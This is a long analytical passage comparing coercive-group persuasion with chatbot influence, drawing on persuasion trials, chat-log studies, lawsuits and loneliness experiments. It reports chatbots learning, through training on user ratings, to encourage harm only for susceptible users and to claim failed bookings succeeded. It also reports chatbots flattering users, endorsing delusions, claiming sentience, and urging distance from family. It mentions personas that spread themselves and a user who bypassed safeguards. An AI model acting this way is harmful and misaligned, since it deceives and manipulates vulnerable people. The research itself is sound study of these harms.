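In 1957, Schein, Hill, Williams and Lubin published a comparison of collaborators and resisters among Americans who had been prisoners in Korea. It came out of the Army's testing of the returning men, in which Schein and others made nearly 4,000 assessments, according to Hamilton's *Spotlight on Edgar Schein* (2023). Schein eventually concluded, in Global Dashboard's summary, that collaborators and the most determined resisters had similar personalities, in that both were inclined to act while other men waited.

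A larger Army study, led by Julius Segal, reached a similar result. Segal's team used records to sort all 3,323 returned Army prisoners into three categories. Fifteen per cent were "participators", whom the Army had considered for court-martial or dishonourable discharge. Five per cent were resisters, who had earned a recommendation for a decoration or committed at least two distinct acts of resistance. The other 80 per cent were "middle men". The team compared 238 participators, 138 resisters and 203 middle men in detail.

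Participators and resisters did not differ significantly in age, education, civilian occupation, marital status, religion, home region, rank or length of service. The middle men stood out more because they were less intelligent and less educated on average, had less military experience and kept to themselves. A captor with the men's files might therefore have guessed who would do something conspicuous, but not whether they would participate or resist. Part of this pattern may come from how the men were categorized, since a quiet man was unlikely to earn either a court-martial or a medal.

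Promises of reward influenced 92 per cent of the participators but only 10 per cent of the resisters. The captors could learn this only by offering rewards and seeing who accepted, so it could not help them predict who would participate. As in Peking, putting everyone through the same procedure sorted the men without any need for prediction.

Even if the groups had really differed, a captor could have learned little from that about any one man. Suppose 60 per cent of participators had some trait and only 30 per cent of the others did. If the captors had picked out everyone with the trait, only about 26 per cent of them would have been participators (0.15 × 0.6 ÷ (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.3)). Hutchins and others later found that American prisoners in Southeast Asia who resisted firmly tended to score higher for achievement, dominance and endurance, but such a finding can be correct and still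 leave most individual cases uncertain.

Conversion might be easier to predict than collaboration. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein and colleagues listed nine things about a prisoner and his situation before imprisonment that seemed to make lasting change more likely. They included a tendency to feel guilty about social privilege, a lack of firm commitments, youth, and a good knowledge of Chinese. One man learned the language in prison and found the pressure much worse once he understood what his cellmates were shouting. Others protected themselves by "forgetting" their Chinese.

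Some items on the list depended on chance. A foreigner who had seen a single act of Communist brutality could be almost immune, because he never believed his captors afterwards. A medical missionary lost all respect for his captors when the soldiers who arrested him mistook his staplers for telegraph keys. To predict the outcome, an official would have had to know about such incidents and how the prisoner had interpreted them.

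Nine yes-or-no factors can combine in 512 ways, far too many to test on fifteen people. Schein and colleagues also found that prisoners minded very different parts of the same routine. Some men were terribly humiliated when the latrine rules made them lose control of their bowels, while others hardly cared. The captors did not have to know who minded what, since they imposed every hardship on all of them.

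Barker also failed to find a profile that would identify future members of the Unification Church. All these comparisons used crude measures, and better ones might predict more accurately. But researchers with files, tests and hindsight could not predict individuals well, so cell leaders and recruiters probably could not either.

### Tailored and untailored persuasion by AI

Researchers can now test what personal information adds by giving it to a persuader in randomly selected conversations and withholding it in the others. AI has made this easier because the same model can hold thousands of conversations under either condition.

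In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and Gallotti (2025) assigned 900 people to short debates against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. In half of the conditions, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 per cent of the time. The paper's other figure, 81 per cent higher odds of agreement, is the same result expressed as odds (64.4 ÷ 35.6 ≈ 1.81). Neither figure means that GPT-4 persuaded most of the people it debated.

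This result compares a machine that had personal information with humans, so it mixes the effect of the machine with the effect of the information. In an earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 without the information had no significant advantage over humans (p = 0.31), but how much the information added is uncertain. If that estimate was about as uncertain as the main one, a p-value of 0.31 corresponds to odds about 20 per cent higher than a human's. Tailoring would then have raised GPT-4's odds by about half, but with only about 75 people in each of the 12 conditions, the true effect could be anything from almost no increase to slightly more than a doubling of the odds.

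Larger studies have found less benefit from personalisation. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages tailored to the reader moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2025, Hackenburg and a larger group reported three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalisation added about half a percentage point, in conversations that typically moved opinions by roughly ten points. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions by as much as 27 per cent. The most successful instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which requires no knowledge of the listener.

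Other results are more favourable to tailoring. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported a set of small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which people were more influenced by messages that ChatGPT had matched to their personality or values. Many of these studies asked people how persuasive they found a message, which does not show that it changed their minds.

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things, and partly because small samples produce more extreme results by chance. Even in the condition without tailoring, the chatbot also gets information about the person, because people say what they believe and why during the conversation, and any competent chatbot will respond to that. Adding their age and education gives it little more. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, GPT-4 argued with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory that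 each of them had described in their own words. Belief fell by about 20 per cent and was still lower two months later. GPT-4 was responding to each person's own reasons, but the experiment did not include an untailored version to show how much this mattered.

A calculation shows why a profile may add so little to an argument. Suppose message A moves 60 per cent of people by 12 points and the rest by 8, while message B moves the first group by 8 and the second by 12. Sending everyone A moves people by 10.4 points on average. Using a profile that picks the better message for 70 per cent of people raises the average to 10.8, and perfect knowledge would raise it only to 12. Tailoring helps most when the wrong choice achieves nothing. A threat to reveal an affair has no effect on someone who never had one, so knowing the victim helps a blackmailer far more than knowing the audience helps a debater.

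None of these trials resembles months in a controlled setting. A debate lasts minutes and concerns one opinion, and the persuader has no second chance. Over months, someone who sees how a person reacts can learn by trial and error what works. If only one of ten approaches would work on a particular person, an uninformed guess has a 10 per cent chance of success in a single conversation, but trying a new approach each week would find the right one within ten weeks, provided the person stays and the failures do not put them off. In that case, a profile would save time without changing the result. But a group could also use those months to collect secrets, which are much more useful than a participant's age. The effect of tailoring in one conversation could therefore be larger or smaller than its effect over a year.

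### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A blackmailer knowingly exploits a particular person's weakness, but a chatbot can learn to treat susceptible people differently without being told to, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training made replies like those rated thumbs-up more likely and replies like those rated thumbs-down less likely.

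In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to provide it. When Williams and colleagues had only 2 per cent of users reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those few and gave the rest appropriate advice. It told them apart by hints in their backgrounds that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

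The incentive to do this is small but persistent. Suppose each user gives a point for the kind of reply they like and takes one away for the other kind. A model that always gives sound advice averages 0.96 points (0.98 − 0.02), and one that always encourages the temptation averages −0.96. To reach 1, a model must distinguish between the users. Once it gives most people sound advice, it can raise its score further only by treating the rest differently.

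Such behaviour is hard to notice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing in ordinary safety training, which hardly reduced the harmful behaviour even when it made up three quarters of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but when the chatbot booked tickets, it stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and turned to a subtler deception, talking users out of booking.

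They point out that a model trained on paid reviewers' ratings usually has no information about the reviewer, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. A model trained on users' own ratings can learn which tricks work on which users. Comparing the two separates influence that uses information about the person from influence that doesn't, and does so more clearly than anything in the history of coercive groups.

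However, the experiment used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful replies. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When they tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became too unstable to produce more harm. The experiment is therefore evidence of what this kind of training can teach a model, but not of how months of talking with such a model would affect someone.

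Later evidence supports part of the argument. Real users do sometimes reward replies that may harm them, and training on their ratings has made a widely used chatbot worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the one that limited flattery. In 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or take over their decisions. But neither case shows a released chatbot singling out susceptible users, which is different from flattering everyone.

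### Which reading of "without prediction" survives

Chinese officials, Scientology and DOS all made people supply information about themselves and used it. Cell leaders, case supervisors and masters also changed what they did according to how a person had responded. Influence "without a model of the person" is therefore the wrong description of coercive groups, whether it means having no information about the person or making no adjustment to them. Surroundings that are the same for everyone can still influence people, as Asch's experiments and the trials with news show, but no coercive group seems to have relied on them alone.

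The groups could still act without knowing in advance how a particular person would react, because they could try something and watch, or make the person reveal what would work. They did need some general expectations, such as that most people fear exposure and will give up a little more once they have given up something. They also needed enough judgment to pick people who would accept the first request.

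Chatbots fit even this reading less well. The model that Williams and colleagues trained had learned which users would reward which replies, and it acted on this from its first message to a new user, without ever having to state a forecast. An experienced recruiter may do the same without being able to explain how. In both cases, "without prediction" can mean only that nobody worked out the prediction in advance.

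## Chat logs, case reports and lawsuits about chatbots

Some people have spent months talking to a chatbot and come to believe that they had discovered new physics or made a machine conscious. Some of their families say they withdrew from everyone else during that time. A chatbot cannot lock a door, open someone's mail or send a friend away, and the user can end the conversation at any moment. Unlike the prisoners in Peking or the guests at Boonville, many of these users kept a written record of nearly everything the chatbot told them.

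### Nineteen people's conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for such users, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was usually GPT-4o.

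The researchers read the logs and listed 28 kinds of message to look for. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model score each one from 0 to 10 for each kind, with the three preceding messages as context. They then checked 560 of the model's labels and agreed with 78 per cent of them.

Each rate in the table is an average over the 19 users. The last column shows how many of the messages Gemini flagged in the check were confirmed by most of the human raters.

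| Message | Average share of that speaker's messages | Users with at least five | Flagged messages confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 19 | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 18 | 13 of 14 |
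| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 17 | 7 of 11 |
| Chatbot explains away contrary evidence | 2.7% | 16 | None flagged |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 19 | 10 of 13 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 18 | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% | 16 | 9 of 10 |

Gemini applied some labels too often. Only four of the 13 "grand significance" labels checked were right. If that held throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12 per cent, but 13 messages are too few to be sure. Its labels for sentience and romance were much more accurate.

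Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, and they had no ordinary users for comparison. GPT-4o may have praised other users about as often. The rates therefore describe what these 19 people experienced, but we cannot tell from them which messages made their conversations go wrong.

### Information

The officials in Peking decided what a prisoner could read, but chatbot users could read anything, so a chatbot could control their information only if they trusted it above other sources. One of the 19 users seems to have trusted a chatbot this much. When the user presented it with articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims about being conscious, the chatbot dismissed them. It then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had worked hard to suppress.

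Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed people with such experiences, including many from the chat-log study. Some had dismissed the concerns of relatives and others around them. One had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

Such cases are extreme. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often milder versions occur. The researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgments, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's values. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models screen the conversations, rate them from "none" to "severe" and summarise the patterns.

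About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. When moderate cases were included, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent for software development. Actual distortion was harder to observe, but in 0.048 per cent of conversations users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for example by acting on it.

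Claude seldom made up facts in these conversations. More often it confirmed what the user already suspected, such as that relatives or government agencies were watching them. The user then made a larger claim, and most conversations of this kind escalated. Chandra and colleagues had simulated this feedback between opinion and reply. A user in this position supplies the doctrine as well as the doubts, whereas at Boonville the lecturers supplied the doctrine.

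These rates are shares of conversations, so they don't show how many people were affected. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. Those could involve 76,000 different people, or 7,600 people who each had ten such conversations that day. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not distinguish between these possibilities or follow anyone for the weeks that milieu control takes.

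### Contacts

A chatbot can affect a user's contact with other people by taking up time, offering a relationship that seems better than the user's others, or advising the user to avoid someone. The Claude study found examples of all three. Some users called Claude the only one who understood them, and some dismissed therapy or family as useless. In conversations about romantic relationships, Claude sometimes called a partner manipulative or toxic and told the user to leave or block them. Some users ended relationships based on these judgments.

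Claude had usually heard only the user's side. But some of those partners may really have been abusive, and leaving them would have made the user freer. The conversation alone may not show whether the advice isolated the user or helped them escape abuse.

Chatbots also sometimes encouraged users to seek help from other people. Among the 19 users, Moore and colleagues found 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10 per cent. In the Claude study, some heavily reliant users avoided other support even though Claude had recommended it. About a quarter of the conversations showing strong reliance involved people whose human support had collapsed, but most involved people who still had some human support.

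The best count of lost contacts comes from *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). It covers 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, 95 by users and 90 by relatives, partners, friends and others. Of these reports, 57 per cent mentioned social isolation and 33 per cent the breakdown of a relationship. The isolation figure depends heavily on who was reporting, because the rates in users' own reports and in other people's differed by 54 percentage points. The form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others, which may have prompted some of the answers.

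Almost half of these users had someone close enough to notice the change and report it. A coercive group would have tried to keep that person away, whereas the chatbots could at most persuade the user to stop listening to that person.

### Three families' lawsuits

The most detailed accusations that chatbots drew people away from others come from lawsuits by bereaved parents. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to her complaint, he had become withdrawn, spent more and more time alone in his bedroom and quit his school basketball team. One character, with which he had a romantic relationship, told him it loved him. His parents noticed something was wrong but did not know the cause.

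Character.AI expressed its sorrow and pointed to new safety features. In court it argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but in May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The company later stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats. In January 2026 it and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's withdrawal or his death.

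Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Their complaint describes an exchange in which Adam said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the side of Adam that Adam let him see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything. The complaint also describes ChatGPT discouraging him from leaving something in view that would have alerted his family.

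In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that it had suggested he seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be quoting accurately from the same log. A single message at a critical moment telling a boy that his brother does not really know him may affect him more than a hundred messages recommending help.

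The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, sued OpenAI in November 2025. They say ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his distance from them in the weeks before his suicide. When he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, it told him that he did not owe anyone his presence just because of a date on the calendar. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to guide people in distress towards real-world support.

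Many more families have sued since then. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three further suits against OpenAI on 16 October. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December. The complaints are written to win a case, so they quote the worst passages from logs that may run to thousands of pages. They are good evidence that a chatbot produced particular words, but weak evidence of how typical those words were or what effect they had.

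### Routine

A chatbot has the least control over a user's daily schedule. It does not set when the user eats, sleeps or goes to work, and in these records the user normally has to open the app. But it is available at every hour and never gets tired, so the conversation can fill as much time as the user gives it.

The most active user in the chat-log study exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots over 583 days, or about 208 a day. If each message took a minute to write or read, the user spent about three and a half hours a day on them. The prisoners in Peking spent up to eight hours a day in lectures, but they were forced to attend. Another user in the study had a single conversation of 5,067 messages.

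Of Morrin and colleagues' 185 reports, 23 per cent described intensive use, 16 per cent described lost sleep and 13 per cent described compulsive use. These are minimum figures, since nobody asked every person about each problem. Losing sleep might make someone easier to persuade, since it made students more willing to sign a false statement, but it is also a common early sign of mania. A person who is up all night with a chatbot may be awake because of the chatbot or because of an illness that has already begun.

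After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50 per cent longer. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot also talk longer and receive more of these messages.

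In the Claude study, a few users voluntarily handed over their routine, asking before nearly every action what to do, including whether to shower or eat first. They worried about reaching their message limit, which suggests they felt unable to manage without the answers. Coercive groups have to impose and enforce a timetable, whereas these users asked for one. They could ignore it without penalty, and the study does not show how many followed the advice for more than a day.

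### Spiralism

Many of the chatbots' users ended up with similar beliefs, although the chatbots had no common doctrine to teach. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a search through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts on Reddit and other sites. Lopez had set out to study psychosis linked to chatbots, but found chatbots with personas that seemed to have "awakened" and that persuaded users to promote the personas' interests, including awakening more of them. The personas shared several very specific themes, above all spirals, and people began to call this set of beliefs "spiralism".

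Lopez thought psychosis was the exception and many cases were fairly harmless, though most seemed to serve the persona more than the user. In the comments, Lopez added that most of these users felt energised and hopeful, and that the chatbot had given many of them an inflated sense of self-importance. According to CivAI's summary of the phenomenon, *Parasitic AI*, about 30 per cent of personas went on to organise a project. Users founded online communities, published manifestos, and circulated "seeds", texts that spread the behaviour. They also wrote "spores", which describe one persona in enough detail to revive it elsewhere, for instance by moving it from GPT-4o to Claude.

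The beliefs could converge without anyone planning it, because the thousands of people who talk to GPT-4o are talking to copies of the same model. Different companies also train their models on much of the same text. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, they usually drifted towards consciousness, gratitude and spiritual themes, and sometimes filled their messages with spiral symbols. No user took part in these conversations, so at least part of the doctrine can come from a model alone.

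Users also copied from one another, so someone who pasted a seed from Reddit into a new conversation had not arrived at spiralism independently. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, notes that the parasite comparison has so far mostly been used to describe the pattern, and asks what the comparison would predict. One prediction is that personas that happen to get copied will become common, whether or not any model or company intends this. A search of public posts would then find mainly those personas, because the ones that never asked users to post would have left no trace.

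Spiralism is an example of influence that no one designed for the people it reached. Very different users received similar ideas, although the chatbot adapted each conversation to the user. But Lopez searched for people who showed the pattern and could not count those who had talked to the same models and lost interest. The posts therefore don't show what share of users a persona could win over. That share may be very small, and it would be smaller still among people with no prior interest in mysticism or conscious machines.

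### Illness and loneliness that came first

Some of these people were ill before they used a chatbot. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 32 per cent of Morrin and colleagues' reports, and a psychotic disorder in 6 per cent. The true figures are probably higher, since 55 per cent of users mentioned a diagnosis of their own but only 9 per cent of relatives and friends mentioned one for the user. In another 45 per cent of the reports, the raters suspected a new mental illness.

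Morrin had earlier told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that the cases his team had analysed involved delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought typical of schizophrenia. This counts against the idea that the chatbots merely gave people who already had schizophrenia a new subject for their delusions, but it does not rule out mania or other conditions.

An existing illness and a harmful chatbot can also both contribute to a person's delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder who says that he brought his delusions to ChatGPT and that it deepened them. Conversion in Peking likewise seemed to require both a prior leaning and pressure from the cell.

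Some users may also have been lonely before they started using a chatbot. Companionship was the most common reason for using one in the 185 reports, though it accounted for only 20 per cent of them. Someone who turns to a chatbot for company probably already had too little of it, and may later be counted as someone the chatbot isolated. Chat logs could help if they showed users mentioning fewer friends over time, but a log starts with the first conversation, when a lonely user may already have lost touch with everyone.

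### Who steered whom

Many users did much to steer the conversations themselves. In the Claude study, most people in conversations that could distort their view of reality actively sought confirmation and built on it. One of the 19 users in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. The chatbot told the user that this had produced a kind of consciousness. The prisoners in Peking also helped write their own confessions, but they were trying to satisfy someone who could punish them.

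Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same logs to estimate how much each side influenced the other. In simplified form, their equation for a user's next message is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's starting tendency. The term z₁ rises with each delusional message from the chatbot, z₂ rises with each one from the user, and both fade as the conversation continues. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

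The model fitted the logs much better when it included chatbots' influence on users, but that influence was modest. A typical user with no recent delusional messages had about a 5 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion in their next message (α = −2.98). The chatbot's average contribution of 0.38 would raise this to about 7 per cent. The strongest effect was that of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. After a chatbot endorsed a delusion, such as a user's claim to have discovered a new force of nature, the odds that it would do so again nearly tripled on average.

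Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. The effect of a chatbot's message still halved in about 0.8 of a turn, compared with 0.5 for a user's message. The model describes how ideas persist within a conversation, and any change of belief that lasted for months would have to build up through repetition.

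The result also depends on timing, which can mislead. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening on the same theory, the chatbot's messages will help to predict the user's even if neither is persuading the other. The labels may add to this problem, because the labelling model was also given the three previous messages and may have been more likely to label a user's message delusional when it followed a delusional reply.

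Researchers can better separate the chatbot's part from the user's by keeping the user's words fixed and changing the chatbot. *DelusionEval* (2026) built 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and tested how newer models responded to them. The newer models still showed behaviours typical of the spirals, so the problem was not limited to the model these people had used. But a replayed transcript cannot show how a real user would have reacted to the new replies.

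### Striking cases among hundreds of millions of users

The studies of delusional users all draw on people who came forward, and several relied on the same support group, the Human Line Project, so they do not independently confirm one another. The group's chief executive was also an author of the study of 185 reports. According to Chandra and colleagues, the group had documented almost 300 cases, which is about one in three million of the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week. The true number is certainly higher, since most people have never heard of the group, but it can't be estimated from these reports.

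Some of these cases would have occurred without chatbots. At a rate of 25 new cases of psychotic illness per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the usual estimates, 900 million users would have about 225,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would talk to a chatbot while becoming ill, and some of their logs would look much like the ones researchers have collected. Journalists and lawyers would hear about the most dramatic cases.

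The timing of the cases gives some reason to suspect that chatbots contributed to the harm. Most of the 86 reports that dated the harm put its start between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. But more people were using chatbots by then, and heavy news coverage from the spring onwards may have led people to recognise and report recent cases.

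### What a log can settle

A chat log records some details that former members of coercive groups could only report from memory. It can show who first suggested that the user was chosen, whether the chatbot advised against calling a sister, and how many hours passed before the user came back. If a company says its chatbot recommended help 100 times, anyone with the full log can check.

It is much harder to tell from a log what someone believed. A user who writes that the chatbot is alive may mean it or may be role-playing with the chatbot, and several of the 19 users began with fiction or role-play. The log also leaves out anything in the person's life that they didn't mention, such as daily phone calls from a brother. Most importantly, a log can't show what would have happened to the same person over those months with a different chatbot, or with none. Randomised trials can provide that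 comparison, at least for milder effects.

To study rare and severe effects such as chatbot-related delusions, researchers would have to choose users before anything went wrong, then follow both them and similar people who seldom use chatbots. If one user in 10,000 developed such a delusion each year, researchers would have to follow 500,000 users for a year to see about 50 cases. Only the chatbot companies have logs on that scale, but they would also need a separate record of which people their users still spent time with.

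## Trials and tests of companion and assistant chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large randomised trials of regular chatbot use. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then compared the groups' loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

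The first version of the paper reported small differences between voice and text, but the revised version reports no significant effect of any randomised factor. In every condition, though, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others.

This second result is only a correlation, because nobody had assigned those people to use the chatbot more. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial cannot correct for that. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not have detected a harm that all nine combinations caused equally.

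### Whether people saw less of each other

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, report a French trial of 12,365 people, one of the largest of its kind so far. They asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the other group, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that this group also spent less time with friends and family in person, although they rated the conversations as pleasant.

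This is the best evidence to date that chatbots can reduce people's contact with one another. The participants used ordinary chatbots that had not been adjusted to reduce contact, and nobody told them to avoid their friends. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) set out two opposite predictions: talking to a chatbot might help people cope and so make them more sociable, or it might take the place of company. The results fit the second prediction but do not show how chatbots reduce contact. Fréget suggested to *Fortune* that a chatbot may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, making the user slightly less inclined to call someone or go out.

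The changes may be small. A trial of this size can usually detect a difference of 0.05 SD, which would move someone only from the 50th to the 52nd percentile of loneliness. The participants also reported their own dinners and meetings, and they knew which group they were in.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the chatbot and how much from examining one's own life every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) provides a little evidence on this. It describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A French group that kept diaries would have shown whether writing about one's troubles every day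 has the same effect as telling them to a chatbot.

Smaller trials have found less harm, or none. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With so few people, the margin of error is about 0.3 SD either way, so the trial could easily have missed effects that the French one could detect.

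Other studies have found benefits. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which a 15-minute conversation with a friendly chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and the benefit recurred when they talked to it daily for a week. These findings do not necessarily contradict the French ones. A chat can relieve loneliness for an evening and still add to it over a month if it replaces a phone call. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which appeared before the French results, also cites mixed evidence. In some studies heavy users were lonelier, in others chatbots reduced loneliness, and one study found no measurable effect.

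No trial has lasted as long as the months people spend immersed in coercive groups. The longest study followed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries for a year and, according to 404 Media, questioned them once a quarter. Hedrih (2026) reports that lonely people tended to turn to chatbots, and that people who used them for company tended to become lonelier later. Knowing which came first makes this more convincing than a single survey, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so a job loss or an illness could still explain both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

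### Warmth and memory

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot can draw people in without knowing them by varying its warmth and its memory separately. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. They added the pattern to make the model warmer and subtracted it to make the model colder, using a multiplier, λ, that ran from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest).

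Each of 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person's chatbot one fixed setting, so its warmth did not depend on what the person was like.

On scales of 0 to 100, people with a warm chatbot felt 10 points better understood than people with a cold one, 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and 6 points keener on future AI companionship. Yet they enjoyed it less over time. The warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

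They classed 23 per cent of participants as showing this pattern. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would have one trend rising and the other falling in this way if both were random noise. The randomised comparison is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Comparing warm chatbots that discussed personal matters with cold ones that discussed politics, the difference was one more person for every 11.

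Warmth had no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD, with a margin from −0.02 to 0.10). This does not conflict with the French trial, because everyone in this study had a chatbot. But people who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who talked about politics, so the subject of the conversations may have caused part of the harm in France.

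Giving chatbots a memory of the user hardly changed how attached users became, and this result matters most for influence without individual prediction. Half of the chatbots could draw on the user's earlier conversations, and users clearly noticed, rating these chatbots' memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and AI in general seem slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points), but most other effects were close to zero.

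Among people whose chatbots remembered nothing between conversations, those with a warm chatbot rated it 13 points higher for adapting to them. A warm manner that isn't tailored to anyone can apparently make people feel known by a system that has no record of them. However, the chatbots did adjust to what users said within a conversation, and four weeks of short conversations may be too little for long-term memory to matter.

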